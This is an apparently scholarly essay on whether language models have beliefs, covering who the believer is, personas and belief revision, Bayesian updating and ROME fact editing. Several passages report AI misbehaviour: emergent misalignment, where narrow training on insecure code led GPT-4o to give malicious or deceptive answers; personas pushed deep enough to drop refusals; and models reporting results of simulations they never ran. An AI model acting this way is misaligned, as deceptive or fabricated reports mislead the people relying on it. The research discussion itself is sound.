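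Researchers at Microsoft made a version of this argument in 2023, when they credited GPT-4 with "profound understanding" of some undergraduate mathematics based on a conversation about it. Grzankowski objects that they were relying on tests designed for people and animals. When a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think that her brain works much as an adult's does, but we have no such reason with a language model. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answers.

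Grzankowski describes a similar case inside a language model. GPT-2 Small was given a sentence that began with John and Mary going shopping and broke off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it correctly chose "Mary" as the next word. A person might reason that John is doing the giving and that people rarely give things to themselves. Researchers found that the model instead uses a circuit that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. This gives the right answer without using the meaning of "gave", and it would fail wherever the repeated name was the right answer.

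A new proof is much better evidence of understanding than an examination result or a completed sentence. The model can't have memorised it, and a shallow rule is unlikely to produce a long argument in which a single bad step would ruin the result. But a model that writes a correct proof may still not understand why the theorem is true, since people can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works. It would be stronger evidence if the model could also say which assumptions the theorem needs, find the mistake in a subtly altered proof and use the main idea on a different problem.

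On the other side, models can also fail at easy tasks. Millière and Buckner report that a superficial change in a task's wording or structure can make performance collapse. Sceptics take this to show that the model had relied on familiarity. Millière and Buckner also warn that a model that fails may still have the skill, because something unrelated can interfere with using it, as when a tired accountant adds a column wrongly. They recommend testing models on new problems with carefully controlled wording and examining the mechanisms that produced the answers.

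For Searle, neither the proofs nor the failures bear on whether a model understands, because even a perfect record would still come from formal operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. If a machine used language as well as people in every context and still lacked "real" understanding, nobody could test for what it lacked. Examining the machine's internals wouldn't help Searle, because researchers can distinguish a circuit that counts names from one that represents giving, but on his view neither would understand anything.

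The mixture is less puzzling if understanding means grasping connections. Understanding why something is true is specific to that thing, so a model could understand why a difficult theorem holds but not why some simpler fact does. Understanding a subject comes in degrees, and failing to connect closely related things counts most against it. If a model proved a theorem about prime numbers but could not apply it to the number 7, that would raise more doubt about its grasp of number theory than misjudging a photograph would.

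Beckmann and Queloz would expect a model's performance to be uneven, because different mechanisms may dominate on different questions. So how easy a question is for people is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. The argument about apples and institutions is logically no harder than the one about apples and fruits, but its odd subject matter was enough for a worse mechanism to dominate.

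## Which thing would be the believer

A chatbot may tell one user that it has no experiences and, in another conversation running on the same weights, describe its rich inner life to someone else. If both replies express beliefs, either one believer contradicts itself or two believers disagree, and nobody can say which without deciding what counts as one believer. Philosophers call this the *individuation problem*. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the problem arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs are only a useful fiction, because that person still has to say which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

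The question of which thing is the believer seldom comes up with people, because each of us normally has one body, one set of memories and one character. With a language model, the equivalents of these do not all belong to one thing. Chalmers lists five conditions that the thing we talk to should meet, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise, and no candidate does well on all of them. It should process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

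### Models, machines and conversations

A model, strictly speaking, is the mathematical function that its architecture and weights define. It is a natural candidate for the believer because it contains everything the network learned in training. Chalmers rejects it, partly because a function is abstract and would exist even if no computer ever ran it. The model also stays the same during a conversation, whereas a believer who hears about Ana's nut allergy gains a new belief. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits all of its behaviour. This last reason is weaker for beliefs about ordinary facts, since the villain and the helpful assistant share most of those.

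The hardware is at least a concrete thing, but machines don't correspond one-to-one with conversations. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine usually works on many conversations at once. A chip would be a very strange believer, since it could be producing a villain's monologue and a user's tax return at the same moment.

A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart. The cart may run on computers around the world, but it is still a real object that keeps what the shopper puts in it. A virtual instance can learn about Ana's allergy. On this view, as on Goldstein's, the two chatbots that disagreed about their inner lives were two believers.

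The difficulty for this view is that a virtual instance ends when the service switches models, which can happen partway through a conversation without the user noticing. For example, the service may send hard questions to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A thread lasts as long as the conversation, but its stored knowledge may change abruptly. It could know an obscure fact and lose it a minute later because the next model had never learned it.

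### Whether anything lasts from one step to the next

Jonathan Birch thinks no lasting believer exists in any of these places. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, set out his argument in order to answer it. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and Birch says that only the text passes from one step to the next. A lasting mind needs *psychological continuity*, which means chains of cause and effect between mental states, as when an experience causes a memory or an intention leads to an action. A doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes does not continue that doctor's mental life. Birch allows that one pass through the network might have momentary mental states, but he calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion.

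Keeling and Street reply that the two doctors are different people, whereas two running copies of one model have identical dispositions. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, it would be much more plausible that the first doctor's mental life continued in the second. They concede that this reply does not cover conversations that move from one model to another.

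Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how attention works. Each layer has several *attention heads*. When the network processes a token, each head computes a *key*, which indexes the information available at that point, and a *value*, which holds the information. The system stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, the head computes a *query*, compares it with the stored keys and adds in the values whose keys match best. The later step therefore uses the results of earlier processing as well as the earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 can draw on 64,000 links to earlier processing (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

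Some of this information resembles an intention. Researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had started the second line and when the transcript did not mention a rabbit. Attention carried the feature forward, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

Birch could reply that the text and the weights together determine everything in the cache. When a service moves a conversation to another machine, it usually discards the cache and rebuilds it by running the transcript through the same model. The rebuilt "rabbit" is almost identical to the old one, but the old one affected it only through the written words. Beckmann and Butlin accept that one could describe this either as a new instance reconstructing its predecessor's history or as a single instance surviving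 an interruption. But Birch is wrong that only text passes from step to step within an unbroken stretch of processing.

Beckmann and Butlin also use attention to argue against the thread. A different model cannot use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. If a new model took over after the words "His hunger", it might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that the conversation would then have a new mind. This is persuasive for plans and passing thoughts, but less so for beliefs that the transcript makes obvious, such as that Ana is allergic to nuts, which both models would probably represent.

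### Characters and the models that play them

On the *simulators* picture, which a writer known as Janus proposed in 2022, a model can produce a vast range of characters but is not itself any of them. It produces a physician from one prompt and a conspiracy theorist from another. Shanahan has defended the similar view that chatbots are best understood as role-playing. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the model as playing a part and refining it as the conversation goes on. On this view, when a chatbot outputs "I believe", the words are more like a line in a play than a report. But an actor also has beliefs offstage, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything similar. Shanahan denied that the bare model believes anything, though he thought it at least made sense to suppose that the whole dialogue system has beliefs.

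Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot is a fictional character in a game of make-believe. The text on the screen is a *prop*, an object that determines what the players are to imagine, as a doll does when children treat it as a baby. The program ELIZA, for example, played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he concluded that such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had thought DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

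People can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, according to Mallory, "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but still useful. "The chatbot thinks the film is on at 8pm" would work the same way.

Mallory's theory covers only the chatbots that existed in 2023, and it leaves open whether networks have internal states with content. His main argument is that the alternative to make-believe is mass delusion. This argument omits the possibility that users think the chatbot has views and are right.

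Keeling and Street offer a test for whether a character's mind exists only in the user's imagination. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him and both tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, they would have no reason to agree, and nothing the ball did could correct them. Two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check their predictions against its reply. This is a good argument against the view that users merely project a mind on to the chatbot. It is less effective against Mallory, because players can also discover facts about a prop.

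The harder question is whether the mind belongs to the character or to whatever plays it. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what Roberta will say next from the queen's desire for order at court. But the queen doesn't have a mind of her own, because Callum could predict the same behaviour from Roberta's beliefs and desires, and could also use them to predict what will happen when the players stop to discuss the rules.

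Keeling and Street think a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta, because several models may contribute to one conversation, and a trained model's output outside dialogues is hard to explain psychologically. They conclude that the mind belongs to the character and exists in the conversation between the user and the model. It could therefore survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes over the name. This account works better for desires than for beliefs, because all of a model's characters draw on the same store of facts, which is something like the knowledge Roberta has while she plays the queen.

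### When playing a believer becomes believing

If a model has its own view of the facts, separate from the characters it plays, that view should stay much the same when the character changes. Sturgeon and colleagues found that it did when they prompted the model to play a role. They also tried changing the model's weights in two ways. In *persona fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 300 questions with answers in a historical figure's voice. *Character training* went further, using a written description of the figure's outlook and self-descriptions written in character.

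They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley discovered this by accident. He and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of their unrelated test questions. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's scale runs from 0, the average score of false statements, to 1, the average score of true ones. In the behavioural tests, Sturgeon and colleagues made the model begin by asserting a claim, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

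| Training | Shift in the probe's score for false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the claims differ. For the historical figures, they were falsehoods that each figure would have accepted, while the shift for emergent misalignment was measured on claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, persona fine-tuning looks like acting, and emergent misalignment looks more like a change of view. Character training is the hardest case to classify because the model usually stood by what it had said and reasoned from it, but the probe's score moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. A dispositionalist would be more inclined than a representationalist to say that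 the model had come to believe the claims.

Researchers have partly explained emergent misalignment by finding *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Pushing the activations along an "evil" direction produces malicious answers on many subjects, and pushing them the other way suppresses such answers. After one model was trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it named Hitler as a dinner guest. The coding example can't have taught it to do that, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contained the disposition and that training only made it active.

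These directions seem to form a fairly simple space. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In the other two, it took 8 and 19. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

Position along that direction affects what a chatbot outputs about itself. Chalmers often gets emails from people who think they have brought out a conscious being in a chatbot, and he calls this character "Aura". When Lu and colleagues led a model into an Aura-like conversation, its activations drifted away from the assistant end. Preventing the drift stopped the Aura-like replies. Beckmann and Butlin then replayed an Aura conversation to Qwen 3 32B and edited only the cached activations from the chatbot's own past turns. They asked it ten times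 who it was. Without the edit it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the edit it called itself a "language model" every time. The transcript was the same both times, which is further evidence against Birch's claim that only text passes between steps.

Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word *persona* for a stable character that a model tends to settle into and that shapes its behaviour on many subjects. Models can play Charles Darwin, but there seems to be no Darwin persona. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. So a model comes closer to believing what its character believes when taking on the character changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects, and when that change survives challenges and extends to the model's representation of what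 is true. The evidence for the assistant and evil personas is fairly good. It is thinner for others, and the map of 275 roles comes from a single study of smaller, openly available models.

### Two ways to count personas

On the *instance-persona view*, a believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If the assistant turns into Aura, one believer replaces another. Each believer then has coherent values, but a problem is that Aura starts with access to everything the assistant had learned or planned in that conversation. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we don't usually think that a new person had acquired his memories.

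The view could also imply too many believers. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As the model read, its activations moved back and forth along the truth direction. It would be odd to say that two believers were taking turns inside it. A defender of the view could reply that the two speakers were only roles, but would then need a reliable way to tell roles from personas.

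The *model-persona view* identifies the believer with the machinery in a model that produces a persona's behaviour, across all the conversations in which that persona appears. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses her account, and gets the same model to take on the same character again. On this view, she would be right to say that she had found Aura again, even though the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one. Two users might also talk to Aura at the same time and give her contradictory news, so that one mind believes both *p* and not-*p*. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is strained, because a person can usually remember an earlier view and reconsider it, whereas neither Aura has access to what the other has heard.

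An example shows how much the views differ. Suppose a service starts two conversations on model M. It switches the first to model N halfway through, but the assistant persona stays active throughout. The second stays on M but drifts from the assistant to another persona, Aura.

| Candidate | Believers | Which they are |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | M and N |
| Hardware | Varies | Every machine that took part |
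| Virtual instance | 3 | M and N in the first conversation, M in the second |
| Thread | 2 | One for each conversation |
| Instance-persona | 4 | As for virtual instances, but with the second conversation divided in two |
| Model-persona | 3 | M's assistant, N's assistant and M's Aura |

### One patient, several lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder had found that one number could predict many of a strong model's decisions. They also tested how far that number belongs to the model or to the instance. They asked a model to reason about how likely it was, for example, that a patient had kidney disease, but did not require it to give a number. For each case, they sampled five of these pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers in each of three settings for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

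If the opening made no difference, answers that shared an opening would be no more alike than other answers about the same patient. To measure how alike they were, Smolin and Wilder calculated

share explained by the opening = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance between openings and V₂ is the variance among answers that follow the same opening. The share was typically about 0.5. For example, if the choice of opening spread the answers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and repeating the question after one opening also spread them by 5 points, the share would be 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5.

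Smolin and Wilder also used the model's answers after one opening to predict its answers after another opening about the same case. The predictions were reasonably good, though answers after the same opening usually predicted better, sometimes much better. They conclude that instances of one model tend to share beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish between them.

That seems right, but the figure of one half is a share of the variation within a case, which may be small. It doesn't mean that half of what a model believes belongs to the instance. A person who thought about the same patient on two mornings might also reach slightly different estimates, and we would not count two people. The questions also required a judgment about an unfamiliar case. For a fact the model had learned thoroughly in training, such as the capital of France, the opening would probably make very little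 difference. The experiment therefore supports attributing a fresh judgment to the instance that reached it, and background knowledge to the model.

### What each theory favours

Interpretationists should choose whichever candidate allows the simplest accurate predictions. Goldstein and Lederman choose the instance, and predict that it will be helpful, honest and harmless while pursuing any goals in its prompt. Beckmann and Butlin object that this prediction does not fit Aura, and that attributing beliefs and desires to personas would work better.

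Functionalism supports treating the virtual instance as the believer, because a belief can combine there with other beliefs and with desires to produce a reply. For an agent like those in Smallville, the believer would also include the file of notes. Dispositionalists can also attribute beliefs to an instance, since it is disposed to answer questions that nobody has asked it. But for general knowledge, Schwitzgebel's stability requirement points towards the model-persona, since the model in its usual persona gives much the same answers across conversations.

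For a representationalist, the believer must include both the representation and the processes that use it. Weights do nothing until they are run, so the best candidate is again the running instance. If further research showed that what a model represents as true regularly depends on its persona, the instance-persona would be a better candidate.

A commitment stored in the weights could belong to the model, or to a model-persona if it has effects only when that persona is active. Each virtual instance of the model also has the commitment, but only because they all start with it, and a thread that passes from one model to another keeps it only as long as those models share it. If developers retrained a model to treat Lyon as the capital of France, every new conversation would begin with that commitment, whereas a user who talked a chatbot into it would change only that conversation.

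## Whether a model can revise what it is committed to

If a user shows a chatbot that a museum has moved, the chatbot can give the new address for the rest of that conversation, but the next user will still get the old one. When a person changes her mind, the change usually lasts. Someone who expects coffee but finds the pot empty stops believing that there is coffee, and she still doesn't believe it an hour later. If beliefs have to be able to change lastingly in response to evidence, a commitment stored in fixed weights may not be a belief.

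### Helton's argument

Grace Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues from how we ought to treat our beliefs to what a belief is. In slightly simplified form:

1. Someone who believes that *p*, and has strong evidence against *p* that nothing else undermines, ought rationally to revise the belief.
2. Someone who ought rationally to revise a mental state can revise it, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
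3. Therefore, someone who believes that *p* and has such evidence can revise the belief.

For Helton, a state that its owner could not revise in response to evidence would be something other than a belief, such as an assumption or a pretence. Helton requires only the ability to revise, so a stubborn person who could change his mind but doesn't still has beliefs. The person also doesn't need to encounter the evidence. Someone who thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana believes it as long as she would revise her view on learning that the capital is Helena.

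A sceptic about language models can add that a deployed model's weights stay the same whatever evidence the model receives. It seems to follow that nothing stored in the weights is a belief, not even the commitment that Paris is the capital of France.

The claim that we ought to revise our beliefs may seem odd if we can't choose what to believe. Helton replies that we also have obligations about emotions. Someone who has needlessly hurt a friend ought to feel remorse, and pretending isn't enough, even if nobody can feel remorse at will. She thinks such failures matter because they show what a person cares about, and holding on to a refuted belief shows too little care for truth. This is a good reply about people, but it is unclear whether a language model cares about anything. If it doesn't, and the obligation depends on caring, the model would have no beliefs on Helton's view even if it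 could rewrite its own weights.

Helton supports the link between "ought" and "can" with the example of someone who can't read Mandarin. This person isn't irrational for keeping a mistaken view that a Mandarin text in front of her refutes, even though she could take classes. For the same reason, a defender of language models can't simply point out that developers could retrain them. Helton also says that revision must be something the believer does, and retraining is something developers do to a model.

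The argument implies that some people lack beliefs they seem to have. Helton imagines that Sheryl has a minor brain lesion that leaves her unable to give up her view that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. She sees flyers about its move to Sundays, and even visits it on a Sunday by accident, but she still tells everyone it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday with her bags. Most functionalists would say that she believes the market is on Fridays. Helton denies this, and argues that sincerely asserting something, acting on it and drawing conclusions from it are not enough for belief. Her example is a teenager in a novel who does all three with the fantasy that her uncle is a vampire, which is her way of coping with his abuse of her.

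The two cases are not very alike. The teenager also believes the truth about her uncle, and that belief sustains the fantasy, but nothing in Sheryl's mind competes with her view about the market. It seems more natural to say that Sheryl has a belief that no longer works properly. Helton herself rejects a similar norm, that we ought to *form* beliefs only on good evidence, because together with "ought implies can", it might imply that people have few beliefs or none. Sheryl's case is the same kind of evidence against the norm of revision, though weaker because she is only one unusual person.

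### What changes within a conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the sceptic that models do learn while they are running. For example, GPT-3 may do better at naming Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. A correction from the user would be a better example, because Helton is concerned with evidence against a belief, and the two nationalities may only show what kind of answer the user wants.

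Goldstein and Levinstein accept that these changes don't alter the weights. If dispositional states are in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, Helton's argument would allow a model to have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The weights would hold representations that guide inference and action but never respond to evidence. A chatbot that answered "Paris" would be forming a belief from a stored representation that was not itself a belief. That sounds strange, though people also form beliefs from visual experiences, which aren't beliefs either.

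This position depends on looking for dispositional beliefs only in the weights, but what a virtual instance is disposed to output also depends on its context. Once it has read that the museum has moved, it is disposed to give the new address if the subject comes up again, even while it is working on something else. The weights may still encode the old address, but a person can likewise remember a friend's old address without believing that the friend still lives there. An instance can therefore apparently revise its dispositional beliefs as well, because the context overrides what the weights would otherwise have produced. The sceptic's argument is stronger against a believer that outlasts the conversation, such as the model or a model-persona.

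Goldstein and Levinstein add that people often forget their beliefs too. But forgetting usually leaves someone with no view, whereas the model goes back to the refuted address in the next conversation. A closer comparison is a man with severe amnesia who hears that the museum has moved and gives the old address an hour later. Most of us would say he believes the museum is at the old address, although no evidence can change his mind for long. If he does believe it, then even if a belief must respond to evidence, the response doesn't have to last.

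### Whether norms are part of what belief is

The rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop. Philosophers call such a rule *constitutive*. Some think belief has a constitutive norm, for instance that one ought to believe something only if it is true. Others think a belief is just a state with a certain causal role, and that we may judge it by whatever standards we like.

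Camila Hernandez Flowerman divides views about belief into three kinds. Some hold that there is no norm of belief. Others, which she calls "mere constitutivist", hold that there is one, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativist views hold that the norm is stronger than that. She argues that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs.

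The conclusion is more surprising for mere constitutivism, which requires so little. If the norm is only that a false belief is incorrect, a model's commitment to the claim that Lyon is the capital of France seems to be incorrect in just that way. A defender of the argument would have to explain why this is not a mistake by the model's own standard. A database may be a useful contrast. If it contains two contradictory entries, the people who maintain it are at fault, and the database has not failed at anything it was trying to do.

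Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, discuss whether models are more like databases or agents. Post-training rewards truth and consistency to some extent, and they cite an argument that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They reply that nobody knows how far training has this effect and how far the model still reproduces the views of the people who wrote its training data. That uncertainty seems a better reason for doubt than the fact that the weights are fixed.

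### Updating by Bayes' rule

For degrees of belief, the usual standard of good revision is Bayes' rule. It gives the credence that someone should have in a hypothesis *H* after learning some evidence *E*:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not-H) · P(not-H)]

P(H) is her credence beforehand, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if *H* were true. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that Montana's capital is Missoula and 0.1 that it is Helena. A friend from Montana says that it is Helena, and she thinks that such friends name the right city 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Her credence in Missoula should then be

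(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32.

If a second friend independently says the same, it should drop to about 0.02.

One can check whether a model's credences are consistent with each other before asking whether it updates them well. Suppose someone gives a team a probability of 0.6 of winning and 0.5 of not winning. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the team wins, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. If she bought both, she would spend $1.10 and get back a dollar whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

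In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether a narrower outcome got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether two descriptions of the same outcome got the same probability. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, the models failed more than half of the scenarios in almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for the probabilities together, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B failed one.

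Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across all their conversations. This result fits the view that each instance is the believer. It is weaker evidence that the model as a whole has no beliefs, because a Dutch book is a very strict test. A model can in principle fail it by answering 0.60 once and 0.61 the next time. Smolin and Wilder could predict strong models' answers across separate prompts, so the answers can be incoherent and still close enough to be useful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that someone can truly hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability.

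Filbry and colleagues tested updating with invented worlds of fictional proteins. A model received a starting probability for each of eight classes of protein, the statistics linking the classes to test results, and then the results of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. Recent models that could reason first were almost exactly right, and their errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. A harder version required a computer simulation, and models that had no way to run one sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and did about as well as an ideal reasoner.

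These impressive results concern calculation more than changing one's mind, because the models had no earlier view about the invented proteins to give up. Giving models evidence against something they learned in training would better test Helton's condition. Hase and colleagues cite work in which people talked chatbots into some false claims but not others, so at least some commitments can change under pressure from a user.

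*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares models' updates with those Bayes' rule requires. Models updated in a nearly Bayesian way when they took in evidence by some methods, but with other methods they seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the tasks the probabilities were meant for. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' underlying probabilities are wrong. In the Montana example, if the friends were really right only half the time, following Bayes' rule exactly would lead the woman to trust them too much. A departure from Bayes' rule is therefore not always a failure to respond to evidence.

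Models' ability to revise their beliefs in response to evidence seems to grow with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated more consistently with the theorem. The ability is also fragile. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games updated in a roughly Bayesian way early on but got worse over long interactions. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first, although its own answers give it no new evidence.

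### How to edit a fact in the weights

Developers can also change a model's weights directly, without giving it any evidence. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for doing this called ROME (rank-one model editing). They first located the fact to be edited by corrupting and restoring activations, as in the Eiffel Tower example. In GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations only at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

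They treat part of a middle layer as a memory in which a matrix *W* turns a *key*, which stands for a subject, into a *value*, which holds facts about it. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) To make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris rather than Seattle:

1. Run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle", and average the relevant activations at the last token to get the key *k*.
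2. Search for a value *v* that would make the model name Paris as the tower's location, without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change *W* so that it turns *k* into *v* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit the damage to other facts. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. The formula is easier to follow if we ignore *C* and suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each. If *W* leaves every key unchanged and the edit must turn (1, 0) into (3, 2), the required change is (2, 2). *W′* adds this change to each output in proportion to how much the key overlaps with (1, 0).

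| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| A subject with no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A subject with some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 2.0) |

In a real model the vectors have thousands of numbers, so most subjects can have keys that overlap very little. But as the third row illustrates, how much an edit changes another fact depends on how similar that fact's key is to the edited one's, not on whether the edit gives any reason to change it.

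### Why an edit may not be a revision

The method specifies which answer to replace, but rational revision also requires changing whatever else depended on it. Hase and colleagues set out 12 problems with treating an edit as a revision of belief. The most important is that a single new claim usually leaves open what else should change. If a model comes to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, that doesn't settle whether it should treat both as American, Canadian, or citizens of some other country. Editing a model to treat the moon as made of cheese leaves even more unsettled. Perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, but it is hard to say what else would have to be different.

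Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London usually knows who said it and in what tone, and can ask whether the speaker means a replica, whereas an edit gives a model only the sentence. The rational conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers rarely check before judging an edited model.

Even the tests for good edits involve debatable judgments. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes a test in which a model is edited to name a different person as the musician Prince's sibling. The edited model should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded it. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. But siblings usually share a mother, so if the new sibling has a different one, a rational person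 might conclude that the two are half-siblings, or begin to doubt who Prince's mother was.

Hase and colleagues avoided such disputes by building a small artificial world in which the right answer was known. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences about people and things, with set statistical links between facts, such as between where someone studied and their likely occupation. A separate Bayesian program calculated how probable each fact should be after an edit. In one case, they changed a woman's place of study to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university but not the new occupation.

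When an edit should have changed a linked answer, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but got the linked fact right only 1% of the time. Before editing, it had been right about the linked facts 97% of the time, so it had probably kept its old answers. The model was tiny and had not learned the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" before the edits, so the 1% should not be taken as an estimate for current models. The result does show that an edit can succeed completely on its target without correcting the facts linked to it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which surveys later work, reports that an edit can succeed on the original prompt but fail with natural questions or after further edits.

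One explanation is that editing doesn't use any ability the model may have to revise its beliefs. Hase and colleagues ask why a few adjustments that make "Cowboy Carter" a more probable answer to a question about Beyoncé's latest album should amount to rationally learning about the album. Training a model to predict the next token in a fixed body of text doesn't obviously teach it to revise its beliefs. But they also mention evidence that models in training sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, so a better editing method might use an ability the model already has.

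It is also unclear how to edit a degree of belief. A model could express 80% confidence by giving the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability near 1 to the statement that it is "80% sure". An edit could change one without the other. And if a model simulates many characters, an edit with no context doesn't specify whose belief it should change.

Developers can edit a model's commitments, but for Helton's purposes, even a perfect edit would not show that the model can revise them. Suppose a surgeon could remove Sheryl's view about the market and replace it with the correct one. Sheryl would be better informed, but she would not have revised her view herself.

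### Otto's notebook and an agent's notes

An agent with written memory can do more to revise its own commitments. In a 1998 example, Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always carries it, can easily consult it and automatically trusts what he has written in it. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the entry in the past.

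Many agents have a file that works like Otto's notebook. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which a language model processes an agent's stored experience to update the agent's beliefs. If an agent finds the museum closed and a notice giving the new address, it can replace the old address in its file and start its next session with the new one. If the file is part of the believer, the agent has dispositional beliefs that it can revise, as Helton requires, although its weights never change. Such an agent also avoids Goldstein and Levinstein's complaint that current agents begin each session from a blank slate.

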